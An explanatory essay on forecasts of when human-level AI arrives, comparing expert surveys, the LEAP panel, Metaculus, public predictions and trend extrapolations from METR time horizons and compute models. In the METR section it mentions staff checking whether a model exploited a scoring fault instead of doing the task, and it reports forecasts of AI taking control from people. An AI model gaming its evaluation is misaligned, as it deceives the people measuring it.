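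People may think of "tasks" as small, separate pieces of work and of an "occupation" as everything a person is responsible for. If so, people asked about HLMI may not be looking for the hardest task. In the Grace and colleagues preprint, respondents put a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, and a 50% chance of HLMI 24 years away, though HLMI covers every task and so presumably that one. The difference is small, and the two questions had different formats, but the result suggests that people do not take "every task" quite literally.

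The survey also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they joined it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gives a median of 19 years until the area reaches human level, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because a specialist in speech recognition can be right about speech recognition without knowing when a machine will replace a surgeon.

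Perhaps respondents include physical work when they think about occupations and forget it when they think about tasks. We can partly check this because everyone in the FAOL group had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. If they were thinking mainly about the limits of robots, one would expect answers such as plumber and electrician. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. Manual jobs are spread over several categories in the American classification that the team used, so their combined total may be larger than any one category suggests. Still, most of these researchers do not seem to have had manual work in mind.

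The phrase "full automation of labor" (FAOL) may also make people think of a world in which machines have taken over all the jobs, which would take longer than building the machines. The question rules this reading out, but after testing its questions by having people talk through their answers aloud, the team thought some might still read adoption into FAOL. The RAND review's misreading of FAOL is poor evidence of how people read the term, because language models did the primary drafting, as Sarma and colleagues disclose, and staff then checked the text.

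The steps leading up to the question also differ. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated and date that too. So they have just spent a few minutes on the hardest case they could think of, and FAOL can't arrive before that job is automated. The HLMI group doesn't go through these steps. Asking a random group the FAOL question without them would test whether they affect the answers.

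Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL answers may therefore include the risk of a war or a collapse that stops AI research, but a rough calculation shows that this cannot explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. By 2037 the HLMI curve reaches about 30% and the FAOL curve 10%. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have to put the chance of a disaster stopping progress within 14 years at about two-thirds, and hardly anyone thinks it is that high.

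Of these explanations, the lead-up probably matters most. It fits the odd result about mathematics, since people seem not to look for the hardest case unless asked. But the survey never varied the lead-up on its own, so this is a guess, and people's different readings of feasibility may add to the effect.

The FAOL answers are also unusually split, which the published date doesn't show. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that individual curves give to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. Some of this may come from mixing the two answer formats, and some from people reading the question differently. The 50% year in the early twenty-second century is therefore mostly a midpoint between two groups. The HLMI answers also vary widely, but they don't split as clearly.

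### What changes when someone else does the arithmetic

Adamczewski wrote new code for the 2023 data and varied the steps that produce the headline result. The table compares the old method with the one he prefers.

| Event and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

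The type of curve mattered least, although the gamma curve can fit an individual's answers badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance of the event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait into one in 5,000. This can happen because, under the squared-error rule, a miss of five percentage points counts no more near 99% than near 50%. Adamczewski considers more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. He tried replacing the gamma with "flexible" curves that pass through all three points, and also tried a fitting rule that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Neither changed the combined curve much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. The flexible curves are his own proprietary product, available through a paid service, so it helps that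 the combined curve barely depends on them.

Taking the median instead of the average changes more. The median curve uses the middle of everyone's probabilities for each year. In the three-person example, this gives Omar's curve, which reaches 10% after 8 years and 90% after 40. The averaged curve reaches 10% after about 6 years and 90% only after 81, because Ruth's high probabilities raise its early part and Ines's low ones hold down its late part. For every question Adamczewski examined, the median also started below the average and later overtook it, which makes the median forecast look more confident.

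It is hard to say whether the average or the median is better. If a minority of respondents expect human-level AI early, the average reflects their forecasts in proportion to their number, while those forecasts may have no effect on the median. But the average barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%. Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. It doesn't work on the ESPAI data because so many curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the whole result zero.

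Capping extreme forecasts makes the geometric mean usable, but the result then depends on the cap. To get roughly what the ordinary average gives, Adamczewski had to treat every probability below 10% as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%, which he finds strange for a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% years. He chose the median instead, though he has very low confidence that it improves on the average. He did so partly because the median gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability.

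Pooling the two questions affects the 50% year more than any other choice. Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are similar enough to count as two wordings of one question, and he gives them equal weight although more than twice as many people answered about HLMI. When he keeps them separate, his method and the old one give very similar 50% years, so nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling. The drop in the 80% year to 2103 must come from using the median, because averaging the pooled curves would have put that year between 2110 and 2843.

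He argues for pooling partly because of how people use the survey. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Publishing the two dates separately was meant to show that the answer is uncertain, but most writers leave out the later FAOL date.

One obvious objection is that 2073 doesn't answer any question the survey asked. Adamczewski replies that neither does 2047, which already mixes the two answer formats, so anyone who objects to mixing on principle would have to report the formats separately too. This is a fair reply, though he himself has only moderate confidence in pooling. The pooled date is a useful warning against quoting 2047 alone, but the two separate curves are more useful to someone who needs the date of a particular event.

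His most confident recommendation is about how to show disagreement. Earlier charts drew a 95% confidence band around the average curve, and a few random individual curves. The band is narrow because the sample is large. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinions. A band covering 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole chart, so Adamczewski shades the middle half of them instead. In his pooled figures, the median for 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the median is 80%, and the middle half runs from 25% to 100%.

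In words, he would report a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of a single year. If that is still too long, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between those dates. This shortest version is less useful for judging an early date, because it leaves out the 20% chance of arrival before 2048.

### What to check before quoting a survey year

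- Which event does the year refer to? If a source gives only the HLMI date, look up the FAOL date from the same round and quote both.
- Did respondents name years, give probabilities, or do some of each? A survey that asked only for years will probably give an earlier date than one that mixed the formats.
- How did the analysts combine the answers? An average of probabilities, a median and an average of years can be far apart, and an average of years is close to meaningless if anyone answered "never".
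- What are the 10% or 20% year and the 80% year, and how much did individuals differ? A confidence interval around the average does not answer the last part.
- Does the date depend on a condition? The HLMI date assumes that science continues undisturbed, and LEAP's AGI date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

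## Using panels, forecasting platforms and public statements

An ESPAI date shows what one sample of researchers thought at one time, and they were not rewarded for accuracy. Expert panels, forecasting websites and public statements offer newer dates. A panel questions the same people repeatedly, users of a forecasting website can change their forecasts on any day, and the head of an AI company can announce a new date in an interview. All of these dates are easy to misread, especially those from the expert panel LEAP.

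### How LEAP recruits and pays its panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to send out a survey of five or six questions roughly every month for at least three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Not everyone answers every survey, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

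The institute looked for experts policymakers were likely to consult. It invited highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers or worked on leading models, economists who study technology, and think tank staff. Participants could also recommend colleagues. Most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

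Of the 4,013 people on the institute's expanded lists, only 280 (7%) completed a survey, compared with 10% for ESPAI in 2024. In industry the share was only 3.5%. The low response is not surprising, since LEAP asks for about forty minutes a month instead of a single reply. The other 59 experts presumably joined through recommendations and similar routes.

The institute could correct for some of the differences between the people who responded and those it invited. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Weighting the answers brought these shares to 12% and 16% and hardly changed the main results, which suggests that these two imbalances had little effect. But weighting can't correct for traits the institute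 didn't measure, such as how soon people already expected AGI when they were invited.

LEAP also offers some evidence on whether ESPAI's shortage of laboratory staff matters. Twenty of LEAP's industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the industry group's forecasts differ little from those of the economists, computer scientists and policy researchers. That makes it less likely that including more laboratory staff would greatly change the date a survey gives, though twenty volunteers are too few to be sure.

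Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy. The prizes depend on a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best on average by stating what they believe. The standard example is the Brier score, which gives a forecast *p* a penalty of (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is *q* therefore expects a penalty of

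*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. If the person believes 30%, answering 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while answering 10% or 50% gives 0.25.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored or rewarded for accuracy any time soon. LEAP therefore mixes long-range questions with ones that resolve within a few years, so that the institute can later identify the most accurate panelists and look at their long-range forecasts. No one yet knows whether accuracy over two years predicts accuracy over decades.

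### What wave 8 asked

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It covered AGI, what might enable or block it by 2040, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and AI's effects on American society. It was the first LEAP survey to repeat an earlier question. In the summer of 2025, panelists had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

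The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these are the same people, a change in who answered cannot explain the rise. AI Impacts had to rule out that explanation separately for the 13-year shift in its 2023 survey. Still, 74% of the panelists stayed within one level of their first forecast.

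However, the repeated question was about impact. LEAP's AGI date from wave 8 has no earlier result to compare it with, so on this point LEAP is still a one-off survey.

Even a three-week survey can become outdated before it closes. When wave 8 opened, the longest software tasks that any measured AI model completed with 80% success took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a result of 3.1 hours. Experts who answered in April did not know that most of the year's expected progress had already happened.

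### Working out LEAP's chance of AGI by 2050

LEAP's median year of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The superforecasters also gave about 80%, but their median year on the same assumption was 2047, so they reach 40% three years earlier.

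The experts' unconditional chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. Their conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and a straight line between those points passes 62.5% in about 2057.

The forecasts are less useful for checking a nearer date. The earliest published point in the experts' forecast is a conditional 25% chance by 2039, or 20% without the condition. LEAP's chance for 2035 can't be higher than that, but these figures don't show whether it is above 10%.

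The multiplication is only approximate because it combines medians from two separate answers. Suppose three panelists give chances of 95%, 80% and 40% for AGI before 2100. For the chance that it arrives by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, they give 90%, 50% and 20%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50% whatever the order, so multiplying them gives 40%. If the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, their individual products are 86%, 40% and 8%, and the median is also 40%. But if the 95% goes with the 20%, the 80% with the 90%, and the 40% with the 50%, the products are 19%, 72% and 20%, and the median is 20%. People who are surest of AGI this century probably also expect it soonest, so the true figure is likely to be close to 40%, though confirming that would require the individual answers.

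LEAP's median of about 2057 is surprisingly late compared with ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI. LEAP's AGI needs no body and may cost more than human labour, so it should arrive first. LEAP also questioned people 16 months later, after a period of fast progress. One possible reason for the later date is that LEAP's definition refers to "every" non-physical occupation, and asking about occupations produced much later dates in ESPAI too. Another is that the panel has to agree that a system qualifies, which may take years after one first does.

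### A share reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional guidance. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cancer cures by itself. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

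The institute first published these figures as the chance of each scenario. Yarrow Bouchard objected on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025), using an election as a comparison. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The pseudonymous blogger titotal then worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

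Let *p* be a panelist's probability of rapid progress. Let *a* be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if it were not. The share that the panelist should expect is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Someone who gives rapid progress a 12% chance, with *a* at 80% and *b* at 15%, should answer 23%. So should someone who gives it a 23% chance and trusts the whole panel to judge correctly, and someone who thinks it impossible but expects 23% of the panel to judge that it happened anyway. Readers can't tell from the published number which of these beliefs a forecaster holds.

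Many panelists may also have answered a simpler question than the one asked. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question. If some people gave their own probability of rapid progress and others gave an expected share, the average of 23% has no clear meaning.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Copies with the old sentence are still online. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper, defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas the institute can count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them. He also said that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, which titotal accepts. But titotal would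 also have asked for each expert's own probability, and that seems right, because most readers want that number.

The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other complaint, that even the slow scenario contains a lot of progress. Panelists had no option for stagnation, so the choices may have raised their expectations. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The complaint is now weaker for software. In May 2026, METR found that a model succeeded at 80% of three-hour tasks, so it can presumably manage half of considerably longer ones. But the household robots still look like a demanding minimum for 2030.

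The AGI question in wave 8 doesn't have the main fault, because it asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The answers are real probabilities, but they are probabilities of a verdict by the panel.

### Metaculus and its forecasters

Anyone can register on Metaculus and forecast. For a question about a date, each user enters a probability curve, which they can revise at any time. The site combines the curves into a community forecast and displays its median. Written resolution criteria, such as the tests described earlier for the two AGI questions, define what counts as the event.

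| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The July figures come from the site's list of questions, which showed about 1,800 forecasters on the first question and 1,900 on the second. In August 2025, the forecast for the harder question was July 2032, so over the year it moved eleven months later and then eight months earlier.

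Over nine months, the forecast date for passing the easier set of tests moved ten months later, so it stayed about two years away even though AI was improving quickly. Perhaps users doubted that anyone would run the tests. The criteria require a single system to pass an old-fashioned conversation contest and also learn an Atari game, and no company needs to demonstrate that combination to sell a product. A delay in running the tests would make the question a poor guide to when AI becomes capable of passing them. For the harder set of tests, the remaining wait shrank from more than seven and a half years to a little over six.

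Metaculus doesn't select its forecasters for knowledge of AI. Bouchard says in a comment on titotal's post that the site is popular among effective altruists and readers of the forum LessWrong, where belief in early AGI is strong. If so, the community median partly reflects who likes to use the site.

The usual reply is that forecasting is a skill of its own. Someone can know a great deal about neural networks without being a well-calibrated forecaster, which means that about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. Forecasters also need to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters told them apart as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

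That supports the reply for events within a year, but AGI is a longer-range question. General forecasting skill also gave no clear advantage on AI in an earlier tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Metaculus users also can't all be assumed to be superforecasters, since they don't have to qualify to take part.

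LEAP's superforecasters, chosen for accuracy rather than knowledge of AI, gave a conditional median only three years earlier than the experts', so a lack of AI expertise doesn't necessarily lead to a date in the early 2030s. Metaculus's different definition, or the kind of people it attracts, seems a better explanation for its early date.

The best forecasters on Metaculus may now be AIs. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. They forecast events due within months, so their success doesn't yet show whether they can predict when AGI will arrive.

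Sentinel, a smaller forecasting group, gives a median of 2039 for artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The range around its combined estimate is 2028 to 2050. Sentinel's date is earlier than LEAP's even though its standard is harder to meet, but Sentinel assumes no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or companies. Someone who expects a long pause in AI development could accept the 2039 figure and still expect superintelligence much later.

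### What named people say

Dates in public statements appear soonest and are usually the hardest to compare. The table includes the dates that three laboratory heads gave in 2025, which LEAP contrasted with its panel's forecasts.

| Who | When | What the date refers to | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Benaich, investor | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI | By November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research and development | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
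| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher, as reported by Mowshowitz | By November 2026 | AIs taking control from people | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, undefined | Probably by January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035, possibly near the early end |
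| Yarrow Bouchard, sceptic | December 2025 | The abilities in LEAP's slow scenario | Well under 0.1% by the end of 2030 |

Only Mowshowitz and Bouchard give anything like a probability, and theirs are for very different events. Benaich's one-line prediction is still the hardest to use, because it states no conditions that could be graded. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the State of AI Report grades a prediction on all of its conditions, not just the easiest.

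Christiano's warning concerns loss of control, which could happen before machines can do every job, or long after, so charting it as "AGI by 2027" would be a mistake. Bouchard's figure is the clearest sceptical forecast in the table, because it gives a year and a list of abilities. It is also extremely confident, and it would be correct if AI lacked just one ability on that long list.

Several people have revised their views in public. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he says progress since then has been faster than he expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, first moved his forecast later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that he changed it to "around 2030" at the end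 of 2025. By April 2026, according to Lee, he expected automated coding in 2028, though the two dates may refer to different milestones.

Many people revised their forecasts after a METR report on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the changes but says people should have made many of them months earlier, on evidence that the companies had already published. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if AI research were not close to fully automated by the end of 2028. He also warns against plans that work only if the decisive events come in 2027. If ten people bring their dates forward after reading the same report, their revisions are closer to one new piece of evidence than to ten.

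News coverage favors people who change their forecasts, since those who keep the same one rarely make headlines. Defense One's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (19 November 2026) said in its headline that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That phrase describes the early end of a probability curve. Someone with a median of 2040 who gives 2027 a 3% chance could honestly say it, and so could someone who thinks 2027 is more likely than not.

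## Building a date from measured trends

A forecaster can also calculate a date instead of asking people for one. The usual recipe is to choose a quantity that rises as AI improves, estimate its growth, name the level that would count as human-level, and solve for the year in which the trend gets there. If the quantity doubles at a steady pace, the last step is

T = T₀ + D × log₂(H / H₀),

where H₀ is the value at time T₀, D is the doubling time and H is the target level.

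The arithmetic is easy, but every input is open to dispute, starting with the choice of what to measure. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but ten more points on a test may be a small improvement or a huge one. If Lewis is right, a straight line on a chart may reflect the test's design more than the pace of AI progress. Forecasters have tried to avoid this problem by using quantities with natural units, such as computing operations, hours of human work or dollars.

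### Biological anchors

The best-known early example is a long draft report on "biological anchors" that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. She wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She began by asking how many computer operations it would take to train such a system.

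Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, so Cotra used biology for reference points. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, for which she assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and used machine-learning results to work out how much training it would need.

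She then estimated how quickly that amount would become affordable. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, cheaper chips reduce its price, and companies spend more on training. These effects multiply, so their doubling rates add. Suppose, in round numbers, that spending doubles every two years, the price of computation halves every two and a half, and algorithms halve the requirement every three. The affordable share of the requirement then doubles 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/3 ≈ 1.23 times a year. If the requirement is a million times too expensive today, it becomes affordable after about 20 doublings, or 16 years. If spending can't grow any further, it takes 27 years.

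Cotra's median year was about 2050. In a 2022 update she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now required only AI that could take over AI research, which could then develop the remaining capabilities.

The weak point was the requirement. At the rates in the example, every factor of ten in the requirement moves the date by 2.7 years, so the childhood and evolution anchors give dates about 46 years apart. No experiment available in 2020 could narrow that range much.

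Forecasters now rely more on measurements of what AI systems can do. Such measurements were hardly possible when those systems could do little useful work by themselves. Models based on computation are still in use. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from these models now fall in the 2030s, and the AI Futures Project's model, described below, still uses computation as its main input. But the most influential measure is METR's time horizon, and Cotra herself now works at METR.

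### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using tasks from two existing collections and 66 new, shorter ones. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check most of the answers.

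METR first pays people to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top hundred universities. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. When it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

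An AI model then attempts the same tasks, using software that lets it use tools and work in many steps. METR now runs each model six times per task, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight for the original study. Staff also check suspicious runs in case the model exploited a fault in the scoring instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. One way to write the curve is

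p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which makes *β* roughly 0.6. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, which shows how much the required reliability matters, although the number itself isn't trustworthy. METR says it publishes no 99% horizons because they would need many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few broken ones.

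The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on any particular task can be higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

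### The latest values and the shortage of long tasks

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

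The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is so high because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and METR was running out of tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Mythos's 80% horizon is shorter, so it is still within the range those tasks can measure. METR estimated it at 3.1 hours, the figure that exceeded LEAP's forecasts in May, although Naam puts it at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

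In November, METR responded to the shortage with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

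William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across that range of easy gains may make past progress look faster than it was. Outside the range, Fithian's curve is close to METR's assumption, which gives some support to extrapolating from several hours upwards.

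### From a horizon to a year

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, so a forecaster might treat a work-year as the target. Reaching it from 12 hours takes log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings. How long they take depends on the period used to estimate the growth rate. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration to four months in 2024. Using new tasks, METR (2026) estimated 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

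The table applies three of these rates to the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 and to an 80% horizon of 3 hours in May 2026. It also shows a shorter and a longer target.

| Target | Starting point | Doublings | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 50% horizon | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work-month | 80% horizon | 5.8 | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
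| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 50% horizon | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Work-year | 80% horizon | 9.4 | August 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 50% horizon | 10.7 | September 2028 | August 2029 | May 2032 |
| Ten work-years | 80% horizon | 12.7 | June 2029 | August 2030 | October 2033 |

The dates run from January 2027 to October 2033, even though they all extend the same series of measurements. A target twelve times longer adds about three and a half doublings. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds two doublings here, but the two starting points come from different models. For Opus 4.6 alone, the difference is 3.4 doublings, or about ten months at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest.

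Errors in the starting value have a limited effect on the forecast date. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 covers a more than elevenfold range, but at a doubling time of four months, that changes the date by only 14 months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it applies to every doubling.

The table assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% longer than the last, the 50% horizon reaches a work-year in mid-2029 instead of July 2028. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a work-year in late 2027 and becomes infinite by June 2029, because the shrinking intervals add up to only 40 months. An infinite horizon would mean that AI does at least as well as people on tasks of any length. METR found that a steady exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than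 a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but a small change in doubling time is hard to detect in a few years of noisy data.

None of this shows that a work-year is the right target, because a machine that can complete a year-long software project half the time may still be unable to run a primary school.

### The model behind "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The group's forecasting model used to rely on METR's horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling them the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. By August 2026 the group described "huge weaknesses" in the method, including that nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to the milestone it wants to date.

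The milestones need defining, because none of them is the same as HLMI or FAOL:

- An *automated coder* exists when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

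The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computation used for training with improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments. This speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster. The group runs the model many times with different assumptions and uses the results to draw a probability curve.

The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The AI Futures Project's August update makes separate estimates from time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The project prefers uplift. A simple version of that method assumes that uplift minus one, which is zero when AI provides no help, doubles at a steady pace. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August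 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

That date depends heavily on how much AI helps now. Kokotajlo regarded an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study of programmers. Using that figure and leaving the rest unchanged gives a date of spring 2030. Higher estimates of uplift come mainly from Anthropic's employees, who reported an average of 4 in April. The authors suspect that such reports are too high.

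All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. They also admit that the agreement could come from choosing parameters that confirmed what they already believed.

| When | Whose forecast | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
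| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Before November 2026 | Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | Median about 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

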